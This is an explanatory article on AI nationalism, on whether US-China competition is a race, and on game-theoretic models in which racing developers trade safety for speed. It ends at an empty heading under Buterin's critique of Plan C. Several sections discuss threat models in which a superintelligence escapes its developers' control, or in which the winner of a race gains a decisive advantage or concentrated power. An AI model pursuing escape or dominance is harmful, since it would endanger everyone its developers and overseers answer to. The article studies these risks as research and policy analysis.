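# AI Nationalism: The Dispute over Treating AI as a National Race

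## What is AI nationalism, and what does it mean to call AI a race?

AI nationalism is the view that a state should develop and control artificial intelligence to gain power relative to other states, and the policies that follow from it. A government acting on this view might fund domestic AI companies, stop foreigners from buying them, or deny a rival the computer chips needed to develop AI. Politicians and executives tend to describe such measures as moves in a race, usually between the United States and China, that one country will win. Supporters argue that the rivalry is real and that falling behind an authoritarian state would be more dangerous than racing it. Critics answer that treating AI as a race speeds up the development of a hazardous technology and undermines the cooperation that would make it safer.

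### Hogarth's prediction

The term goes back to Ian Hogarth's June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. Hogarth, a British technology investor who later chaired the UK's AI safety taskforce, predicted that progress in machine learning (software that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules) would disrupt economies and armies so much that governments would have to step in. They would back big domestic firms as "national champions", block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. He expected the resulting arms race to speed up AI development and bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

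The instability would have three sources. Commercial AI would create vast new businesses and destroy millions of jobs, and in the extreme case the country that invested most effectively would have the strongest economy. Military AI, from cyberattack to autonomous weapons, might give supremacy to whoever invested earliest and most aggressively. Hogarth thought the most profound source might be AI that speeds up research. For example, a state's lead in AI could let it build the first viable fusion reactor.

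Hogarth also listed the measures governments take in response, roughly from most to least common. Funding research came first, followed by setting helpful standards, subsidising venture capital, investing directly in companies and becoming their customer. Next came blocking foreigners' acquisitions, then their investments, then their partnerships with domestic firms. Nationalisation came last. Hogarth expected the rarer measures to become much more common.

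Countries without leading AI companies of their own had the worst prospects. In 2018 the seven largest AI companies were all American or Chinese, which made every other country what Hogarth called a "customer state". The essay quotes a forecast by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that governments unable to tax foreign AI companies to support their own displaced workers will have to bargain with the US or China. They would accept welfare subsidies and let American or Chinese companies keep profiting from their people. Hogarth thought this would be a new kind of colonialism. In a small early example, Zimbabwe agreed in March 2018 to send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a Chinese startup, in return for access to the facial recognition technology that the data would improve.

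Lee's welfare bargain is still a forecast, but dependence on foreign AI is already a political issue. In 2026 the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the reaction abroad was mainly about Washington holding a "kill switch", and less about the model's dangerous capabilities.

Hogarth did not welcome the future he described. He wanted AI to become a global public good under an organisation somewhere between Wikipedia and the United Nations. In the meantime, he advised smaller countries to protect their AI companies, and asked whether Britain should buy back DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had acquired for £400 million in 2014. To reconcile these positions, he borrowed George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which is defensive, and nationalism, which seeks power.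 The distinction is hard for outsiders to apply, because a government could block a takeover for either motive.

### Building AI at home and holding others back

The trade scholar Susan Aaronson (2024), in *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, focused on effects instead. In her usage, a state that pays for research or trains engineers is promoting domestic AI, but it practises AI nationalism when its policies hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, whether or not anyone intended that. Her examples include shutting foreign firms out of computing incentives, requiring local content, and export controls, which are government limits on selling or supplying listed technology, such as AI chips, abroad. Because intent is not required, the category can be broad enough to include privacy laws that restrict sending personal data across borders, which may distort trade in AI even though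 their drafters had a different purpose.

Much of what governments do is aimed at building AI. Aaronson cites a survey of 68 countries and the European Union that found that 43 had a national AI strategy. Many of these governments want sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing capacity that a country controls itself. An article in Lawfare distinguishes a strong version, in which every component is domestic, from a weak version, in which trusted allies may hold some control.

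The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, uses the term more broadly than Aaronson and in the plural. Its collection *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) covers the investment, regulation and public spending that governments use to promote their countries' strength in AI. Several contributors doubt that such spending brings independence. When the UK put close to $1.5 billion into computing capacity, Microsoft pledged nearly double that for cloud infrastructure in the country, so the state's push also enlarged an American supplier's role. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025), Aaronson reached the compatible conclusion that nationalist policies appear to help the countries that already have the largest technology firms.

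One word therefore covers three different activities. The first is national investment, such as India building a public computing facility for its startups, which need not leave anyone else worse off. The second is competition for markets, where one supplier often takes customers from another, but the market can grow and buyers benefit from the rivalry. The third is a contest for military or political dominance, where each country wants to be ahead of its rivals, so a rival's progress counts as a loss even when one's own country is progressing too. The dispute over AI nationalism is mostly about the third, and much confusion comes from using evidence of investment or market competition to prove that a contest for dominance is under way.

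The categories overlap, because an economic lead can become a military one. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) gives the example of industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their national product per head, while Russia's rose by 7 percent. Europe turned its economic advantage into military power, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. A government might therefore reasonably worry about falling behind in AI even if nobody built a weapon with it.

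### How AI came to look like a race

In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. That same year Vladimir Putin told Russians that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, wrote in its 2021 final report that America "must win" the AI competition with China. In October 2022 the US government imposed its first broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Aaronson argues that AI nationalism took hold in the United States after China declared AI a top national priority, and then spread to American allies and trading partners.

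### What a race has that competition lacks

A race has a finish line, a winner, and a prize that the runners cannot share. Competition can exist without these, as it has among car makers, who have competed for more than a century without anyone winning the car industry. Kerry McInerney's essay *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?* describes the idea behind talk of an AI race as a zero-sum game, in which every gain is somebody else's loss and the winner gets the best technology and, with it, economic, political and military dominance over all other nations. McInerney also argues that this idea is persuasive partly because of old Western fears of Asia. The commission's 2021 report called the contest a "values competition", and in McInerney's view such language makes a clash of civilisations look both inevitable and just. This argument is about why the framing persuades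 people, and it leaves open whether the rivalry is real.

The space race had a finish line everyone could see, the Moon landing. For AI, the usual candidate is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. (The White House has recently begun using the word for AI in general, as Liu and Widder (2026) note in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, but that is a much weaker sense.) Superintelligence works as a finish line only if it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that this assumption might motivate the United States to race, although they think it also shows why racing would be so dangerous. If the assumption holds, a lead of a few months at the right moment could decide the race. If superintelligence arrives by degrees, or rivals reach it close together, or armies need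 years to make use of it, there may be no single moment at which anyone wins.

Without a finish line, "leading" is hard to define. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the frontier moves and a lead lasts only if its holder keeps improving. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* which capabilities a country must lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination. Rhodium Group says in *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

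Parts of the prize are easy to share. An open-weight model is one that anyone may download and run, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that releases one gives the capability to users everywhere, including its own country's rivals. Higher productivity and better medicine can also spread across borders. But a decisive military advantage can't be shared, because it consists in others not having it. Speakers seldom specify which of these they have in mind, though whether "race" is the right word depends heavily on the answer.

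### Arms race or innovation race

"Arms race" has a narrower, technical meaning in the study of war. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more nations of roughly comparable strength, with closely linked foreign and defence policies, raise military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. The United States and China arguably meet the conditions on rivalry and strength, but Scharre found that AI did not meet the one on spending. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. That estimate is too old to show whether AI meets the spending condition in 2026. Scharre's other argument is less dated. He points out that AI is a general-purpose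 technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most private investment in it does not go into weapons.

Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind, even if neither wants a fight. A military that automates its defences to react faster gives its rival a reason to automate too, and both may end up with less control over their forces than before.

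In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The Dangerous Image of the 'AI Arms Race'"), the German researchers Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) propose a different replacement, "geopolitical innovation race", after analysing 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. In an arms race, on their account, unified states compete over weapons for security, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In an innovation race, networks of firms, governments and universities compete for money and status as well as security, the technology is mostly civilian, and cooperation can benefit everyone. The strategy papers fit the innovation race better, though not neatly, because governments sometimes write of relative advantage and sometimes of mutual gain. Strategy papers are also governments' own accounts of themselves, and the ones quoted date from 2017 to 2021, before the chip controls.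 Schmid and colleagues note that state and industry in the United States have drawn closer since 2025.

Hogarth said that he meant "arms race" partly literally but mainly figuratively, for any competition in which what an actor gains depends partly on being stronger than a competitor. Many later speakers have used the phrase without that qualification.

### Companies race as well

Much of the racing is between firms. In 2018 Hogarth judged that the big technology companies knew more about machine learning than any government and were spending far more on it. Their interests did not always match those of their home governments. Google, for example, decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 of its employees protested against the work.

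The economist Diane Coyle thinks this corporate rivalry helps explain why the arms race metaphor persists. In the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), she observes that the leading AI companies, which are American and Chinese, are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share. People are tempted to project this fight onto nations, a projection she calls misleading. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that race talk shields the companies from regulation, because any demand for accountability starts to look like harm to the national interest. The rivalry also matters for policy because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, would keep competing with one another even if China dropped out.

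### Two questions

The dispute over AI nationalism involves two questions. The first is whether nations are in fact racing towards something that only one of them can have. The second, which arises either way, is whether talking and acting as if they are makes things better or worse. People can agree about the first and disagree about the second, or the reverse. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, already distinguished the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. Scharre denied that an AI arms race existed, yet feared that belief in one would push militaries to field systems they had not properly tested. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated".

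## How could racing, or talk of a race, make AI less safe?

AI developers have limited time, staff and computing power, and they cannot use the same resources to make a system both safer and more capable. If finishing first matters enough, each developer has a reason to take slightly fewer precautions than its rivals. The rivals have the same reason, so safety may keep falling until nobody gains by cutting it further. Researchers have built mathematical models of this race to the bottom. The models also help explain the claim that talk of a race is itself harmful, because one of their variables is how much each competitor minds losing, which such talk could increase.

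### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which reflects its skill and resources, and each chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

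The contest also depends on enmity, *e*, which measures how much each team minds a rival's victory. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, so it does not care who wins when *e* = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. Another number, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Capabilities fall at random between 0 and µ, so when µ is large the teams tend to be far apart in capability, and skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

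Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all *n* teams choose the same *s*, and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *se*, the difference in value to the team between its own success and a rival's. But its wins are now more likely by ε to end in disaster, and it wins one time in *n*, so it loses ε/*n*. Gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

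With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the risk is 50 percent. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero. With five teams at full enmity, the risk rises to 80 percent, because a team that will probably lose has little to fear from making its own AI more dangerous. But if each team knows just its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. A larger field can then be slightly safer when capability matters a great deal.

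µ depends largely on the technology, so Armstrong and colleagues saw more room to reduce enmity, for example by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects. AI nationalism tends to work against all three.

### Does it help to know where the rival stands?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. For two teams at full enmity, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

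| What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, and it is unlikely to win unless its rivals are weak too. Once capabilities are public, even a strong leader will take risks if the runner-up is close behind. (At low enmity and low µ the order can change, and public knowledge can be safer than private.)

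This result would be awkward for anyone who wants governments to be more open about their AI programmes, but it depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped that assumption and added an element of luck. In their model, a higher score only improves a state's odds, and a number they call decisiveness, *m*, determines by how much. A state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 62 percent of the time at *m* = 5 and more than 99 percent at *m* = 50, which is close to the original model.

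How information affects safety depends on how much luck matters in the race. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. When luck matters more, cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, so close rivals do it less. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge once *m*, which is lower when luck matters more, falls below about 6. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but no real government is completely ignorant.

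Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to rise as a technology matures, citing the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and funding rose steeply. If AI follows the same path, openness about capabilities does the most good early and may become risky near the end. Fudenberg and Koh give another reason against secrecy in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where they find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

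### An example with two states

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of enmity more clearly. Two states are developing a powerful AI, and each chooses to be careful or fast. A fast state always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A careful winner causes a catastrophe 5 percent of the time and a fast winner 25 percent of the time. Each state values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at *v* and a catastrophe at 0. In the earlier model's terms, *v* is 1 − *e*, so a low *v* means high enmity.

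If both states are careful, each wins half the time and 95 percent of the wins are safe. That is worth 0.475 to each, plus 0.475*v* for the times when the rival wins. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| One state's choice | *v* = 0, rival careful | *v* = 0, rival fast | *v* = 0.8, rival careful | *v* = 0.8, rival fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.475 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.6 |
| Fast | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.675 |

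At *v* = 0, each state does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast, and each gets 0.375, with a 25 percent risk of catastrophe. If both had been careful, each would have got 0.475, and the risk would have been 5 percent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At *v* = 0.8, a state does better by being careful if its rival is careful (0.855 versus 0.75) and by going fast if its rival is fast (0.675 versus 0.6). Mutual care is now stable, and so is mutual racing. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. The game becomes a stag hunt when 0.475(1 + *v*) rises above 0.75, at a *v* of about 0.58.

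Now suppose that both states are at *v* = 0.8 and being careful, and that politicians in one of them persuade the public that a rival's victory would be intolerable. That state's *v* drops to 0.3, and it now prefers to go fast, even though the technology is the same and the rival has done nothing. The second state then does better by going fast as well, although its own *v* is still 0.8. One side's framing is enough to end the cooperation. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in their model, where a democracy that cares more about avoiding disaster still takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than it would against another democracy.

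A smaller drop in *v* also does harm, because a state then has to trust its rival more for care to be worthwhile. At *v* = 0.8, a state should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 42 percent likely to be careful. At *v* = 0.6, where mutual care is still barely stable, the threshold rises to 94 percent.

Friendlier talk does less to end a race than hostile talk does to start one. A state that is careful while its rival is fast gets 0.75*v*, but it would get 0.375(1 + *v*) by matching the rival's speed, which is more for every *v* below 1. So once both states are racing, neither will slow down alone, however little it minds losing. Friendlier talk can make it stable for both to be careful, but each state still needs some reason to believe that the other will slow down too.

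The severity of the catastrophe affects a state's decision only if that decision changes the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a case where the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision, and fear of being beaten drives both into an arms race. The catastrophe also cancels out in the worked example when the rival is fast, since the risk is then 25 percent whatever a state does. But when the rival is careful, a state that speeds up creates the extra risk itself, so a worse catastrophe gives it more reason not to. A government that regards the catastrophe as extinction, and its rival's victory as merely very bad, should have a *v* close to 1.

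### Could a careful state still win?

Mutual racing persists in the model because of the rule that a fast state always beats a careful one. At *v* = 0.8, if a careful state could beat a fast rival more than about 21 percent of the time, it would prefer to be careful even against that rival, and mutual racing would no longer be stable.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops this possibility more fully. In it, two states choose between racing towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing to make development safe. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. The result depends most on how much harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, but also on how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

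For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, mutual racing is the only stable outcome. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual racing and a mutual pause are both stable. Above that, each state would pause even if its rival raced. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing ahead is less tempting when it may not secure a win.

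When states are unevenly matched, the leader may pause because it expects to win safely, while the laggard races because it has a slim chance of overtaking. Hostility also matters. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not how bad any government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning. The thresholds in the model depend on that comparison.

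Mutual racing can also be an equilibrium when competitors continuously adjust their speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that do this while safety research advances at a fixed rate. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and holding back are both equilibria. Faster safety research favours holding back, but the racing equilibrium remains even when it advances almost as fast as AI.

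### From talk to behaviour

None of these models has a variable for rhetoric, but Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper on the race narrative partly explains how rhetoric could affect safety. They thought that race rhetoric could do harm even if nobody seriously pursued the race, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and governance and makes cooperation harder. An actual race would add the risk of conflict, and winning it would bring further dangers. In the worked example, rhetoric could encourage corner-cutting by lowering *v* or by convincing a state that its rival is already going fast.

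The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" is an extreme example of the first. It ranks defeat as worse than nuclear war, which means a *v* below zero on the scale used here. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

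Researchers can build the same attitude into a model without mentioning it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a "rivalry coefficient". This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which every country cuts safety to the minimum. But the formula leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do, so a country that maximised it would always want more capability, even with no rivalry. The model describes governments that have already stopped caring about safety, so it cannot explain why they would stop.

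Rhetoric affects the second quantity, a state's belief about its rival, through the security dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis to explain that the dilemma is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI fits that description well, since a model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. When capabilities are this hard to judge, governments rely more on statements about intentions. Chinese planners therefore have every reason to take it seriously when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes of democracies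 using AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a phrase Katzke and Futerman point out.

Talk has fed an arms build-up before. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States built as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to its own 40. This is good evidence that exaggerated claims can start a build-up. But Khrushchev was exaggerating his own country's strength, while critics of the AI race mostly accuse Americans of exaggerating China's.

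A central claim in Rendall and colleagues' paper is that American race talk could provoke China into a contest it has not clearly joined. Ó hÉigeartaigh reads China's intentions the same way, but others dispute this reading. Even if it is right, the argument has a weakness, because Chinese officials can also see American chip controls and data centres and would probably react to those whatever American politicians said. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the policies.

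### What the winner would face

The payoffs in the worked example include only one danger, an accident. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence creates other dangers, which follow from the racers' own assumptions that the first owner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care most about survival.

The first danger is war, because a state that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage has a reason to attack the rival's data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, in which case there would be nobody to race. The United States might keep the project secret, though its construction sites, energy use and supply chains would probably give it away. Or China might hold off because it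 expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. They make this last point against the common defence of racing, that a lead gives a country time to make AI safe.

The second is loss of control. An advantage is decisive only if rivals cannot catch up, so capabilities must improve extremely quickly, leaving little time to work out how to control them. The third is concentration of power. A system that could defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who control it enormous power at home, so winning the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

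Rendall and colleagues give a slightly different list of three risks: losing the race, war and loss of control. They are less sure about war, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and because it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They also cite James Fearon, a political scientist who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage, which weakens the case for both a preventive attack and racing.

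Rendall and colleagues say a race would make loss of control more likely. It would leave less time for research on controlling AI, take money and staff away from that research, make it harder for the United States and China to work on it jointly, and encourage secrecy that limits public debate. They want countries to share any safety techniques they find, since no state gains if its rival loses control. If shared techniques cut the fast state's risk in the worked example from 25 percent to 10 percent, a race would be much less deadly. But states would also be more tempted to move fast, and mutual care would be stable only above a *v* of about 0.89. On these numbers, sharing safety research is still worthwhile, though it would not make racing less likely.

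Katzke and Futerman conclude from their three dangers that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same, so an agreement could survive fairly poor verification. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. In the worked example at *v* = 0.6, which is also a stag hunt, a state needs to be 94 percent sure that its rival will hold back.

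Katzke and Futerman reach a stag hunt because they define holding back differently from the worked example, where treating defeat as about as bad as a catastrophe, as they do, means *v* = 0 and a prisoner's dilemma. In the worked example, one of the careful states still wins, whereas for Katzke and Futerman neither state builds superintelligence and neither is at the other's mercy. If that status quo is worth more to each state than the 0.75 it could get by racing alone, mutual restraint is stable even at *v* = 0.

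Much therefore depends on whether countries can realistically choose not to build. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, so the countries in their model can decide only how fast to go. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, they speed up. When it doesn't, they may still speed up, but cooperation is more stable. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which restraint fails. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the United States cared only about its survival, it would build it.

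Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also compare AI competition to a stag hunt, but for a different reason. They argue that a race is for something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can keep from the other. AI models are the opposite. A company can shut users out, as OpenAI did in China, but one country's use of a model does not prevent another's, as China's freely downloadable DeepSeek models show. In their stag hunt, the reward for cooperating is partly the gains from trade and partly the avoidance of shared mistakes, such as reckless deployment in a conflict.

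The inference does not quite work, because whether a situation is a stag hunt depends on how each player ranks the outcomes, not on whether people can share a good or be kept from using it. Two countries could share AI models freely while each still preferred to be well ahead of the other. Babic and Wong's argument is stronger for commercial AI, where a rival's success brings cheaper products and useful inventions, and *v* may well be high. It does not apply to a decisive military advantage, which cannot be shared and which people in the dispute fear most.

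### Do governments choose as the models assume?

All of these models treat a state as a single player that weighs gains and losses. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that policy results from contests within countries. An American president faces an election every four years, and may favour a policy that pays off before the next one over a policy that is better for the country in the long run. Companies want contracts and light regulation. *v* is therefore hardly a single number, and the people who lobby hardest for speed may not be those who would be harmed by a disaster.

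The historical record gives the models mixed support. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare four cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Americans saw that they were close behind and sped up. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons but know they are far behind the nuclear powers have stayed out of that race. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a wider contest, and the missile build-up followed from a false belief about Soviet strength. All four cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, and the cases mostly show how fast states built and give little evidence of how many precautions those states dropped.

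Two details in the same paper fit less well with the idea that states race only in response to a rival. The United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, although it had known since 1961 that it was far ahead. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Once a race has created budgets, organisations and careers, it may continue even without a rival.

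Experiments can isolate the incentives more cleanly, but they use ordinary people instead of governments. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

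The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that cautious people would play more safely than others. The data supported neither prediction. Players were just as willing to choose the unsafe option at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. The odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the opponent made one. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but this effect was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

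These patterns came from an exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be replicated. They also come from a game in which a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Still, the participants copied their opponent's last move and barely responded to the size of the danger, unlike the players in the models. If governments behave similarly, warnings about catastrophe may slow a race less than Roussel and colleagues expect, and visible restraint by one side may slow it more. However, Fernández Domingos and Han put every participant in a race, so their experiment cannot show whether people would have played more safely if nobody had called it one.

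## What does Vitalik Buterin argue?

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues that a group should not rush to build powerful AI before everyone else just because it trusts itself with the technology. Its rivals trust themselves too, and if they all act on that belief, they end up in a race. Buterin published the essay on 28 November in reply to the American blogger Scott Alexander. He says he has only medium confidence in his claims, and thinks anyone more certain about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

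### Two forecasts

Buterin starts from two schools of thought about AI's future. One expects AI to keep improving without replacing everything people do, at least for now, which would make it a revolution about as big as industrialisation or the internet. Even this milder forecast is alarming for countries that fall behind. Buterin recalls the 19th century, when people outside Europe faced industrialised opponents without industry of their own. He thinks anyone who holds this view should want all humanity to share AI, so that a few people in one country can't decide who will be a second-class citizen.

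The other school thinks AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Even if AI never takes over, it will soon create problems in cybersecurity, biosecurity and politics that societies need much more time to prepare for. Buterin says it is natural to be horrified that people who sincerely believe this are still building the technology at full speed.

Both forecasts are reasons to oppose one group racing ahead, but they support different remedies. People who expect a second industrial revolution will want AI to spread quickly and widely, while those who expect a catastrophe will want it to slow down and may not want the most dangerous models to spread at all. Much of the difficulty in Buterin's proposals comes from trying to satisfy both groups.

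His historical example also supports a more nationalist conclusion. Japan responded to the European powers by industrialising as fast as it could, and a government that fears a repeat of the 19th century may prefer to do the same rather than wait for the leaders to share.

### Jingoism and Plan C

Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for a position he rejects. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. It covers companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that it is vital to make AI act in line with human values. SURA holds that these companies must stop building frontier AI even if they expect others to continue, and that their employees should quit, including those who work on safety. A country that came to share this view, such as a future United States,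 should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expected China to continue.

Alexander's first choice is a negotiated worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. He doubts it will happen, and he calls everything else Plan C. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks that in a large share of the futures that go well, Plan A fails and Plan C works. He therefore wants people to campaign for a pause while preparing for its failure, and he thinks SURA would wreck those preparations by taking the most careful companies and researchers out of the race.

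Buterin criticises a specific version of Plan C. In his summary, the companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and concentrate on making one AI as safe as possible. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

Buterin thinks Plan C and a tweet by the US technology entrepreneur Suhail "amount to basically the exact same thing", even though Plan C sounds wiser and more careful than the tweet, whose tone he calls "openly domineering and jingoistic". He sees the same argument in both, that AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore speed up to get there before the bad guys.

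Buterin's comparison is right about how Plan C affects rivals. Until the moment of danger, a company following the plan behaves much as a jingoist would want it to, and a rival watching from outside has little reason to treat it differently. After that moment the company should act differently from a jingoist, because it has promised to use its lead to work on safety and a jingoist has not. If it kept that promise, the two plans would turn out differently. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists some of his reasons for doubting that it could. People may not know how to align a powerful system at all, its capabilities may be impossible to separate from its safety properties, and the leader may lose control under the pressure of the race.

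Buterin calls what he opposes jingoism, not AI nationalism. His target is also somewhat broader, since a company could follow Plan C without caring about its government's power. In practice the two overlap, because the companies Alexander hopes will lead are mostly American and many of the rivals they need to stay ahead of are Chinese. A policy that held back Chinese AI, such as export controls on chips, would help Plan C whatever the motive behind it.

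In December 2025 Buterin said that claims of China racing to superintelligence are "often overstated". If he is right, the jingoists' case is much less urgent. His objection to Plan C would still hold, because the plan could go wrong just as easily if it involved two companies in San Francisco.

### What if everyone did it?

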